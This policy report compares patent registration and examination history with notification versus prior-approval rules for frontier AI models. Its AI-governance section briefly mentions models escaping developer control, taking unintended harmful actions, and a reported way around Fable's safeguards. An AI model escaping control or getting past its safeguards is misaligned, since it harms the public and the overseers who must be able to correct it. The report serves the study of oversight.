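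Examiners could also miss old inventions that nobody had written down. In 1868 Nelson Green received a patent on a method of reaching groundwater by driving a pointed pipe into the earth, which he had used for his regiment during the Civil War. His partners demanded at least ten dollars a well from farmers as far away as Oregon and filed thousands of suits. People argued for years about whether Green had been the first to use the method. An examiner in Washington could search patents and books, but would have had little chance of finding out whether soldiers or farmers had already used it.

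Nobody knows how many lawsuits there would have been if registration had continued. Beauchamp's figures begin in 1840, when most patents in force were unexamined, so there is no earlier rate to compare with later ones. Examination quite possibly prevented many suits over worthless patents while suits over valuable ones multiplied. In his report for 1857, Holt praised the American system for sparing inventors the ruinous litigation of Europe, where governments granted patents without examining them. But he also described American inventors who came to his office with no money left after spending their fourteen-year patent terms in court.

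### Were examined patents easier to sell?

Most inventors had too little money to manufacture for the whole country, so they often earned their living by selling or licensing their patents. A buyer who suspects a patent is void will pay little for it, or will first pay a lawyer to investigate. If examination made patents more trustworthy, inventors should have been able to sell them more easily.

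In a 2001 article that Swanson cites, Zorina Khan and Kenneth Sokoloff argued that this is what happened. They found that patent assignments, the legal transfers of a patent or a share in one, increased after 1836, and they take this to mean that buyers thought the patents were worth more. Recorded sales are sensible evidence because buyers were risking their own money, whereas the commissioners and patent agents who praised the system had an interest in doing so.

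But the 1836 Act also let buyers of territorial rights sue if they recorded the sale, so recorded assignments would probably have risen after 1836 even if Congress had kept registration. The fire destroyed seven volumes of assignment records, so earlier sales are harder to count. And the number of sales doesn't directly measure the price of a patent.

People were buying and selling patent rights before 1836. Woodworth and his partner were selling rights to the planing machine across the country soon after he patented it in 1828. Nearly 40 per cent of the litigated patents in Beauchamp's 1840 sample had changed hands before the lawsuit, and most patents in force that year were unexamined. However, litigated patents were probably more valuable than average.

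Some buyers wanted a patent because they could sue on it. In 1878 Hubert Howson, a leading patent lawyer in Philadelphia, described speculators who searched the model rooms for a neglected patent that they could buy, have reissued to resemble a successful invention, and enforce against manufacturers who had never heard of it. These purchases also counted as assignments. The increase in sales is reasonable evidence that examined patents were worth more to their owners, but part of that value came from demands on people who used the inventions.

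## When does it pay to examine every application before granting it?

Examination pays when the harm avoided by stopping bad patents is greater than the cost of checking every application plus the loss from refusing some good inventions by mistake. On rough figures for 1836 it probably did pay, though the answer depends on how much of the money people spent on void patents was a real loss to the country. Since 2001 American scholars have disagreed about whether more examination would be worth its cost, largely because nobody had measured how many bad patents it would stop.

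### A formula

Examining an application costs *e* on average, mostly for the examiner's time. A share *b* of applications are bad, because the invention is old or fails another of the law's tests, and the examiners catch a share *q* of those. They also refuse a share *r* of the good ones by mistake, and each mistake costs *v*. The average cost of examining an application, including mistaken refusals, is therefore e + (1 − b)rv.

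If nobody examines, the bad applications become patents. Each bad patent has a chance *d* of causing a lawsuit that costs *L*, and it does other harm *h*, for example when a trader drops a product to avoid a dispute. Examination prevents this only for the bad applications that examiners catch, so its average benefit is bq(dL + h). It pays to examine when

e + (1 − b)rv < bq(dL + h)

Examining every application achieves little if few applications are bad, because examiners then spend most of their time checking inventions that deserve patents. It also achieves little if examiners miss most of the bad applications, since the public pays for the check and still gets most of the void patents, or if hardly anyone asserts bad patents.

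The formula leaves out delay, which harms every honest applicant to some degree. The harm was modest for inventors like Pell but would be far greater for a developer waiting for an AI licence. The formula also ignores people who never apply because they expect a refusal, so it undervalues examination if most of them had bad applications and overvalues it if many had good ones.

### The figures for 1836

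Some of the numbers for 1836 come from the statute and the Senate committee. The rest are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 1,000 | Roughly the committee's projection for 1836, when nearly every application became a patent |
| e, cost of examining one | $12 | The whole authorised staff cost about $11,550 a year. This is too high, since a registry needs clerks too |
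| b, share that are bad | 40% | Assumption |
| q, share of bad ones caught | 75% | Assumption |
| r, share of good ones refused | 5% | Assumption. With b and q, it gives a refusal rate of 33%, close to Ellsworth's estimate |
| v, loss from a wrongful refusal | $500 | Assumption |
| d, chance of a lawsuit | 5% | Assumption |
| L, cost of a lawsuit | $500 | Assumption |
| h, other harm | Up to $750 | Ruggles's "several hundred thousand dollars" a year, taken as $300,000 and divided among 400 bad patents |

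With these numbers, examining an application costs $12 for the work and $15 for the risk of a wrongful refusal, or $27 in all. If every dollar paid for a void patent counts as harm, the benefit is 0.3 × ($25 + $750), or about $232, which is more than eight times the cost.

But much of that money was a transfer. When a shopkeeper pays Pell ten dollars for the right to sell an old kind of flue, Pell gains what the shopkeeper loses, so the country as a whole has lost nothing yet. The real losses are the time they spend arguing, the stoves that nobody makes because of the higher cost, and the useful work a swindler could have done instead of swindling. If only a tenth of the payments is a real loss, h falls to $75 and the benefit to $30, barely more than the cost. Examination breaks even when about nine cents of every dollar paid is a real loss.

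The $500 loss from a wrongful refusal is also partly a transfer, because customers keep the royalties that the refused inventor would have collected. If the real loss is again a tenth, or $50, the cost of examination drops to $13.50 and the break-even point to less than three cents in the dollar.

So examination was probably worth its cost in 1836. The least reliable figure is the committee's estimate, and if it was ten times too high, that conclusion is doubtful. The number of applications also matters, because an examiner's salary is the same however few there are. One examiner's $1,500 salary came to $1.50 an application in 1836, but would have come to $68 for each of the 22 patents granted in 1794.

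### When lawsuits do the job better

The formula takes the chance and cost of a lawsuit as given. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) studied the wider question of when a government should set rules in advance and when it should let injured people sue afterwards. He identified four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would actually sue them, and how much each method costs to run.

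If lawsuits worked perfectly, inspectors would be unnecessary. In the simple model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will keep spending on safety as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. The incentive weakens if the firm can't pay in full or often avoids being sued. A court can correct for the second problem by raising the damages. If only one injurer in four is caught, that one should pay four times the harm.

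Under American patent law between 1793 and 1836, a patentee who had collected ten dollars from each of fifty shopkeepers and then lost in court to the fifty-first would lose his patent, but he faced no penalty based on what he had already taken. The sums were also small. Shavell points out that people will not sue over a harm smaller than the cost of suing, even when the other side could have prevented it at tiny expense. A miller asked to pay a small fee for using a bevelled gudgeon is in that position. Few lawsuits may therefore mean that the bad patents were harmless, or only that each victim lost too little to sue.

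Neither lawsuits nor examination has as clear an advantage in knowledge. Lawsuits make use of what victims know, including earlier uses that nobody had written down for an examiner to find. But the Patent Office could search ten thousand specifications, which an honest inventor in Albany could not easily do.

Courts have an advantage in running costs because they act only when there is a dispute, while examiners must look at every application. But each dispute is expensive. According to Shavell, a number of estimates put the legal and other costs of the American liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

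Governments can also combine examination with lawsuits, as Congress did from 1836. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell assumes that regulators know too little and that lawsuits deter too little. He finds that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone.

### Lemley's case for a quick look

By the late 1990s American examiners were spending about eighteen hours on each application, spread over two or three years, and critics wanted them to spend more. Mark Lemley, a law professor and practising patent lawyer, disagreed. His *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) argues that most patents never matter to anyone but their owners, so it is cheaper to examine closely only the few that people fight over.

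About two million patents were in force, and their owners filed about 1,600 lawsuits a year. Lemley estimated that at most two per cent of patents ever led to a suit and fewer than one in five hundred to a trial. Nearly two-thirds of patents lapsed early because their owners stopped paying renewal fees. Companies often wanted patents to impress investors or to have something to trade if a rival sued, and validity mattered little for those purposes.

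Lemley then estimated what would happen if examiners had thirty-six hours for each application. He assumed that the average cost of getting an original application through the office, including lawyers' fees, would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, and that the numbers of applications and patents would each fall by a tenth. Applicants and the office together would spend an extra $1.52 billion a year. Lawsuits and licence negotiations cost about $2.62 billion a year, so a tenth fewer patents would save $262 million.

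Some people pay for a licence on a bad patent because that is cheaper than fighting it, and more examination would prevent some of these payments. Lemley estimated that the extra hours would save at most $443 million a year in this way. Most of this money is a transfer, like the money paid for void patents in the 1830s, and Lemley noted that the real cost is the business that the payments prevent. Even if all of it is counted, the total savings come to about $705 million, less than half of the extra cost.

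The result depends heavily on the guess that eighteen more hours would stop only one patent in ten. Courts were invalidating 46 per cent of the patents whose validity they decided in a final judgment. When Lemley assumed the extra hours would stop that many, the savings on lawsuits and licensing rose to $1.21 billion, still less than the $1.52 billion the hours would cost. But this test left out the payments on bad patents. If they grow in proportion, they reach about $2 billion, and doubling the hours would pay if even a sixth of that were a real loss.

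Lemley thought such a high catch rate was implausible, with good reason. Even after an examiner had "finally" rejected an application, the applicant could file it again as often as he liked, so the examiner could get rid of a persistent applicant only by granting the patent.

### Kieff's case for registration

If brief examination is better than careful examination, no examination might be better still. *Law and Economics of Present Patent-Obtaining Rules* (Kieff, 2003) tests that idea with a model system in which the office registers patents without examining them. The office would put every specification online and charge a modest fee, perhaps $1,000, to discourage junk applications. Courts would presume patents valid less strongly, or not at all, since no official had checked them.

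Kieff argued that a competitor usually has the best evidence against a patent and a strong incentive to gather it and show it to a judge. An examiner who has never worked in the industry would have to spend much more to learn the same thing. Waiting also helps, because by the time of a lawsuit it is clear which patents matter.

One of Kieff's examples shows how much a patent lawsuit can cost. In 1999 Amazon sued Barnes & Noble over a patent on letting a returning customer buy something with one click. A judge ordered Barnes & Noble to require at least two clicks for each purchase during the Christmas season, but an appeal court later cancelled the order because there were serious doubts about the patent's validity. Kieff estimated that Barnes & Noble's lawyers cost more than a million dollars in the first seven weeks, and probably at least another million by the end of the appeal.

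Barnes & Noble could afford that. Kieff's system corrects several faults of the 1793 Act, notably the difficulty of getting copies of patents, but it still relies on whoever receives a demand to defend everyone else. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), argued that patents often create a "grave imbalance of incentives" between an owner and a challenger. The owner stands to lose income from the whole industry, while a challenger, like a miller who fought the gudgeon patent, would win as much for its competitors as for itself. Kieff's system would work best between large companies and worst for the kind of people who paid for void patents in the 1830s.

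### Measuring what the extra hours would do

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, also law professors, found a way to measure what Lemley had to guess. The office gives examiners fewer hours for each application after every promotion. In the field of compound tools, for example, a junior examiner at grade GS-7 got 19.7 hours and a senior one at GS-14 got 10.2. Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after promotion, adjusting for experience and for changes over time, to see what happened when examiners had less time.

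The examiners granted more patents with each promotion, and the evidence suggests this wasn't because they had become better at recognising good inventions. Among inventions whose owners also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, those approved by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be patented there than those approved by GS-7 examiners. The applications handled by GS-14 examiners also led to lawsuits 1.78 times as often. In a separate book chapter, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) concluded that invalid patents were much more likely than valid ones to end up in court. Lemley, however, had assumed that the patents extra examination would stop were no more likely than others to cause lawsuits.

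Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, used these results to redo Lemley's calculation.

| Effect of doubling examiners' hours | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% | 44% |
| Applicants' costs | Rise by half | Fall by $301 million a year |
| Total extra cost a year | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
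| Total saving a year | $262 million | $904 million |

The $660 million would cover examiners' pay, benefits and other costs for 7.7 million more hours. Most of the saving would come from patent owners bringing 2,436 fewer lawsuits a year, counting each patent in a lawsuit separately, at about $235,000 each. That is $572 million, or $491 million after discounting, because the lawsuits would come years after the examination. Fewer trials before the Patent Office's own board, which has reconsidered granted patents since 2012, would save another $112 million. Applicants would save the remaining $301 million in lawyers' fees, because examiners with more time would settle each application in fewer rounds of letters.

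That last item is the least certain, and without it the saving is $603 million, slightly less than the cost. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, asks whether more examination time would mean fewer rounds. But Frakes and Wasserman put no dollar value on *h*, the other harm that bad patents do, such as higher prices and blocked inventions. If that harm is just $57 million a year, doubling the hours breaks even without any saving for applicants. Lemley's estimate of payments on bad patents was several times that amount.

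IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) argued against the professors' proposal. IPWatchdog is a news site for patent lawyers and owners, who have an interest in easy approval. Its founder, Gene Quinn, objected that the professors wrongly assumed examiners could find the best evidence of earlier inventions if they had more time. He also said the office already had trouble hiring and keeping enough good people, a complaint Charles Page had made in 1853.

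Quinn is right that examiners cannot find some earlier inventions. But the estimates are based on what examiners did when they had more time, and for senior examiners the doubled hours are within the range already observed. GS-14 examiners decide nearly three-fifths of all applications. With twice the time, a GS-14 examiner would have 20.4 hours for a compound tool, close to what a GS-7 examiner gets now. The hiring problem is harder to answer. Jotwell questions whether the office, which had about 8,000 examiners and received about 600,000 applications a year, could find more people of the same quality.

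Longer examinations would at first mean a longer queue at the patent office, where more than 800,000 applications were already waiting for an examiner's first review in early 2025. Lemley had warned about this delay, which affects every applicant, while slow litigation affects only the few patents that people fight over. Courts settled the validity of those patents an average of 8.6 years after the grant.

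### Registration in other countries

Until the twentieth century, Britain also registered patents without checking whether the inventions were new. In 1901 a committee under Sir Edward Fry reported that about 42 per cent of the patents it had checked covered things at least partly described in earlier British specifications. This is close to the 40 per cent assumed above for the United States in 1836, though a patent on an invention that was only partly old could often have survived with a narrower claim.

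Parliament responded in 1902 with a modest form of examination, which began in 1905. Officials searched British specifications from the previous fifty years. At first, when they found an earlier version of the invention, they could only add a reference to it in the new patent to warn the public. Ellsworth had suggested much the same thing in 1836. Within a few years Parliament also let the office refuse a patent when an earlier one had claimed the whole invention.

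The Netherlands went the other way, from examination to registration. It had examined patents since 1912, but by the 1990s most applicants seeking protection there went to the European Patent Office, which examines applications on behalf of many countries. Keeping a full staff of Dutch examiners for the few who remained made little sense, just as a full-time examiner would have been expensive for the few American applications of 1794. Under a 1995 law, the Dutch office began to register patents without judging them. It now searches for earlier inventions and gives the applicant the results, but it can't refuse a patent because of what it finds. The Dutch government has since proposed a return to examination.

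The Swiss patent office has long checked applications for some requirements, but not for whether the invention is new. In March 2024 the Swiss parliament passed a law under which every application will get a search, and a full examination if somebody requests one. This partly answers Lemley's objection, since a full examination happens only when someone thinks the invention is worth the cost.

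## Which rules for frontier AI models work by notification and which by prior approval?

On paper, nearly all the rules now in force for frontier models work by notification or public disclosure. The American state laws and the European Union's AI Act also work that way in practice. China calls its process filing in its rules, but it has in practice approved chatbots one at a time since 2023. In the summer of 2026 the United States government also began deciding when particular models could reach the public, under a framework it calls voluntary. One bill now before Congress would require approval by law, and other proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them.

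In 2023 OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful AI models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS. President Biden chose a lighter rule that October, ordering developers to report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

| Rule | What the developer files | Who judges before release | Standard | Default rule |
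|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with similar laws in New York and Illinois | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and confidential incident reports | Nobody | The developer's own framework | Release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold, technical documents, incident reports | Nobody, though the Commission can act afterwards | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks | Release goes ahead |
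| China's filing system | A security self-assessment, details of training data, test results | Provincial and national internet regulators | Mainly rules on content | On paper, the algorithm filing can follow the launch; in practice the launch waits |
| US Executive Order 14409, as written | Access to the model for up to 30 days | The NSA decides only whether the order covers the model | A classified test of hacking ability | Release goes ahead |
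| The same order, as applied in June and July 2026 | Access to the model and the release plan | The administration | None that the public can read | Release waits |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing tied to a release, under the goals dated so far | An auditor whom the company hires | Control standards due in January 2027 | Release goes ahead |

### State laws that rely on disclosure

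California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. By the day of release, the company must also publish a report covering the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of the risk assessments.

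No official has to read these documents before the model comes out. The company publishes them on its website, so the state learns of the model when everyone else does. California does receive some reports in confidence, through the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster response agency. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

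California requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks rather than pass a state safety test, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer breaks its framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to break. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, argues that how detailed the frameworks should be is one of the choices that will shape the system for years.

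Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Writing strict rules too early may lock in bad ones, and waiting may leave the public exposed, so California asks the companies for information that can support better rules later. The public can't yet judge how well this works, because the Office of Emergency Services keeps incident reports confidential and doesn't have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

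New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by AEI, a conservative think tank that favors starting with mandatory transparency while the technology is changing so fast. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have no obligations to that office yet.

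The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026, proposed a federal version of this approach. It would have required developers to review their frameworks every year, publish important changes within thirty days, and release a report on each new model by the day they deployed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that these duties closely followed the state laws. The draft would also have suspended state laws on model development for three years.

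### The European duty to notify

If the San Francisco company wants customers in Europe, it must also deal with the European Commission. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they may have to give notice before training has finished. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. That ruling determines which duties apply, but it doesn't determine whether the company may release the model.

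A developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the serious risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can show that it meets these duties by following a July 2025 code of practice. Companies that sign the safety part of the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model at about the time of release.

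These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could receive notices but could not fine developers who failed to send them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, testing models itself, and fining a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

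European officials can order a released model off the market if they find a serious risk, which makes their system stronger than a pure notification regime. Unlike a licensing authority, they can't delay a planned release by doing nothing. California's officials can go to court for a fine, but SB 53 gives them no power to take a model down.

### How filing became approval in China

Chinese regulations call their procedure *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing" or "putting on record". The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and other uses not open to the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm.

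For the filing, the Measures rely on China's rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in 2022. Those rules give a provider ten working days after launching a service to file its papers. If the papers are complete, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, must record the filing and issue a number within thirty working days. From this text alone, the regulator's duty would seem ministerial, much like the American Secretary of State's under the 1793 patent law.

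The security assessment changed that. A draft of the Measures from April 2023 would have required providers to submit an assessment before offering a service to the public. The final text dropped the word "before" and referred to existing rules instead, but the companies still waited for clearance. The search company Baidu had been testing its chatbot Ernie Bot with invited users since March 2023. It opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August, the same day as several rivals that had also received clearance.

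In April 2024 the regulator made it harder to launch without a filing number by telling providers to display the name and number of the registered model behind each live service. A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model registers through a simpler process with the regulator's local office.

The standard also became more precise. A technical document of February 2024 set out what the security assessment should contain, and a version of it became a national standard in November 2025. The provider must check samples of its training data by hand, keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and write at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 of these questions, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that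 it ought to answer.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also put their own questions to companies' models, to check whether the answers fitted "core socialist values". An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. It was handling far more cases than any Western authority, though most were chatbots that no other country would count as frontier models. The system is prior approval in practice, but a company can train a model of any size without asking permission. The regulator's test is mainly about what a chatbot tells the public, and it gives less weight to catastrophic risks such as help with weapons.

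### What the American executive order allows

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after the AI developer Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually capable at hacking. The order directs several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

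The agencies also had sixty days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is likely to be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, an earlier version of the order allowed ninety days.

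The thirty days therefore end when selected partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before the public does. The order also gives no official the power to refuse a release. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That disclaimer only stops officials from using the order's own framework as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 expressly preserves every agency's existing legal authority. The Commerce Department already had authority over exports, and it used that authority on Anthropic ten days after the order.

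### What happened to Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in criticizing the episode. Anthropic had no reliable way to comply, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the government later let a small group of approved cyber defenders use Mythos again. Fable returned to the public some weeks later with new limits on what it would do, and it passed more requests to weaker models.

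OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government, saying the government had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On 8 July, twelve days after the planned date, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

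The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the steps in this sequence together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The Cato Institute reached almost the same conclusion, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The two organisations seldom agree, as the Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that wants stronger AI rules and Cato generally opposes government approval of new products.

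They also make the same criticisms. The administration has published neither a standard for when a model is too dangerous nor its reasons for restricting one, and companies have no set way to appeal. Cato considers the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines deeply flawed, but thinks it is better in these respects because its officials must decide on technical grounds under powers that Congress defined. Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to have the export controls lifted. Cato says the government relied on verbal evidence about a way around Fable's safeguards, which another private company had raised.

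The GPT-5.6 case fits the licensing label better than the Anthropic case does. The government acted against Anthropic's models after their release, which was closer to a recall than to prior approval. OpenAI held back the launch of GPT-5.6 when officials asked and went ahead when they agreed, but it had no legal duty to comply. The Center for American Progress thinks the company did so because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible, though OpenAI described the request as part of its regular contact with the government.

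Cato concludes that companies which avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but its own evidence suggests that even developers who followed the framework exactly could be restricted. Anthropic said that it had let officials test the model and that they had assured it the model was safe, but the Commerce Department restricted the model anyway. After June, the safest course for developers was to get the administration's agreement before launching.

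Reddy explains why a developer would come forward even without threats. The test is classified, so a company has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Developers could still refuse, and the framework would become irrelevant if enough of them did. Reddy thinks this unlikely after what happened in June, and notes that the government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models.

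The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Several senators had also written to ask for details. The secrecy matters partly because access to the best models is valuable. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell if the rules were unpublished.

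### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, whose chairs include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals.

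The accord calls for each company to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and to hire an outside auditor to do the same, by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is not binding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

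The accord adds an outside reviewer to a system that otherwise depends on the companies and the administration. But each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the four goals requires a company to wait for the auditor's opinion before releasing a model. Setting a deadline for hiring auditors also does little to define their work. The audits' effect will depend on how much the auditors are allowed to see, and on whether a bad report goes to the government or only to the company that paid for it.

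### The bills in Congress

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the safety part of the Great American AI Act into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. It used California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Its requirements grew with the size of the developer, and the largest developers would have had to publish a risk framework and submit to independent audits.

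This first version relied mainly on disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it left developers to decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The group also criticized the bill because it would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk immediately and permanently, while the private auditors meant to check the companies would have taken years to establish.

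Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a different bill, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, and appeared the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced theirs. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Because this power applies to models already in use, it could accompany either notification or licensing.

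In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court, which would answer one of Cato's complaints about the present system. The draft would have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests, and they had published no text.

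That month, opponents also blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before its release. Access alone is closer to notification than to licensing, because officials could study the model but would need another power to stop its release. The summer's events showed that an administration can easily find such a power.

By early December the proposals had become much stronger. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. On 2 December Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

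*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable reversal from July.

| Bill | What the developer provides | Who tests the model | Standard | Default rule |
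|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Access for evaluation | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it |
| MONITOR Act | Access for evaluation and a request for approval | Independent organisations | The new regulator's conditions for approval | Release waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Access for officials who work inside the company | Government evaluators | Safety standards set by the government | Release apparently goes ahead unless the government blocks it |

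Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. It would also move the decision to a regulator that Congress created for the purpose.

They nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them, whereas a licence for release would come too late to prevent harm from a model the company was already running on its own computers. The act would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. Jacobs's office, which set out the plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), said violations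 would also carry civil penalties.

The SAFE AI Act also covers the speed of development, which no other American proposal does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds and maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let the center ban fully automated AI research.

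If the regulator had too few staff, models would wait in a queue for approval under the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act has stricter standards, but it appears to allow release by default, in which case a model that nobody had time to block would be released.

Timing is another weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after eighteen months, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, the government would have a strong power to stop models but few published rules on when to use it, much as it has since June.

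Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help all three bills, but any of them would still need the signature of a president whose order disclaimed licensing.

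## Who would examine frontier AI models, and can they keep up?

The Western bodies that would examine frontier models are small, and the two with the most testing experience can't make a developer hand over a model. If seven leading developers had to submit every new model for a thirty-day review, about twelve models would be under review at any moment, and the American testing center has about thirty people. More staff would shorten the queue, but testers would still find it much easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

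### Who tests models now

The main American body for testing frontier AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The National Security Agency decides whether a model falls under the June executive order.

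Congress gives the US center $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from Transformer, a news site on AI policy. The British institute has roughly 100 employees, more than three times as many as the US center, so the center probably employs about thirty people.

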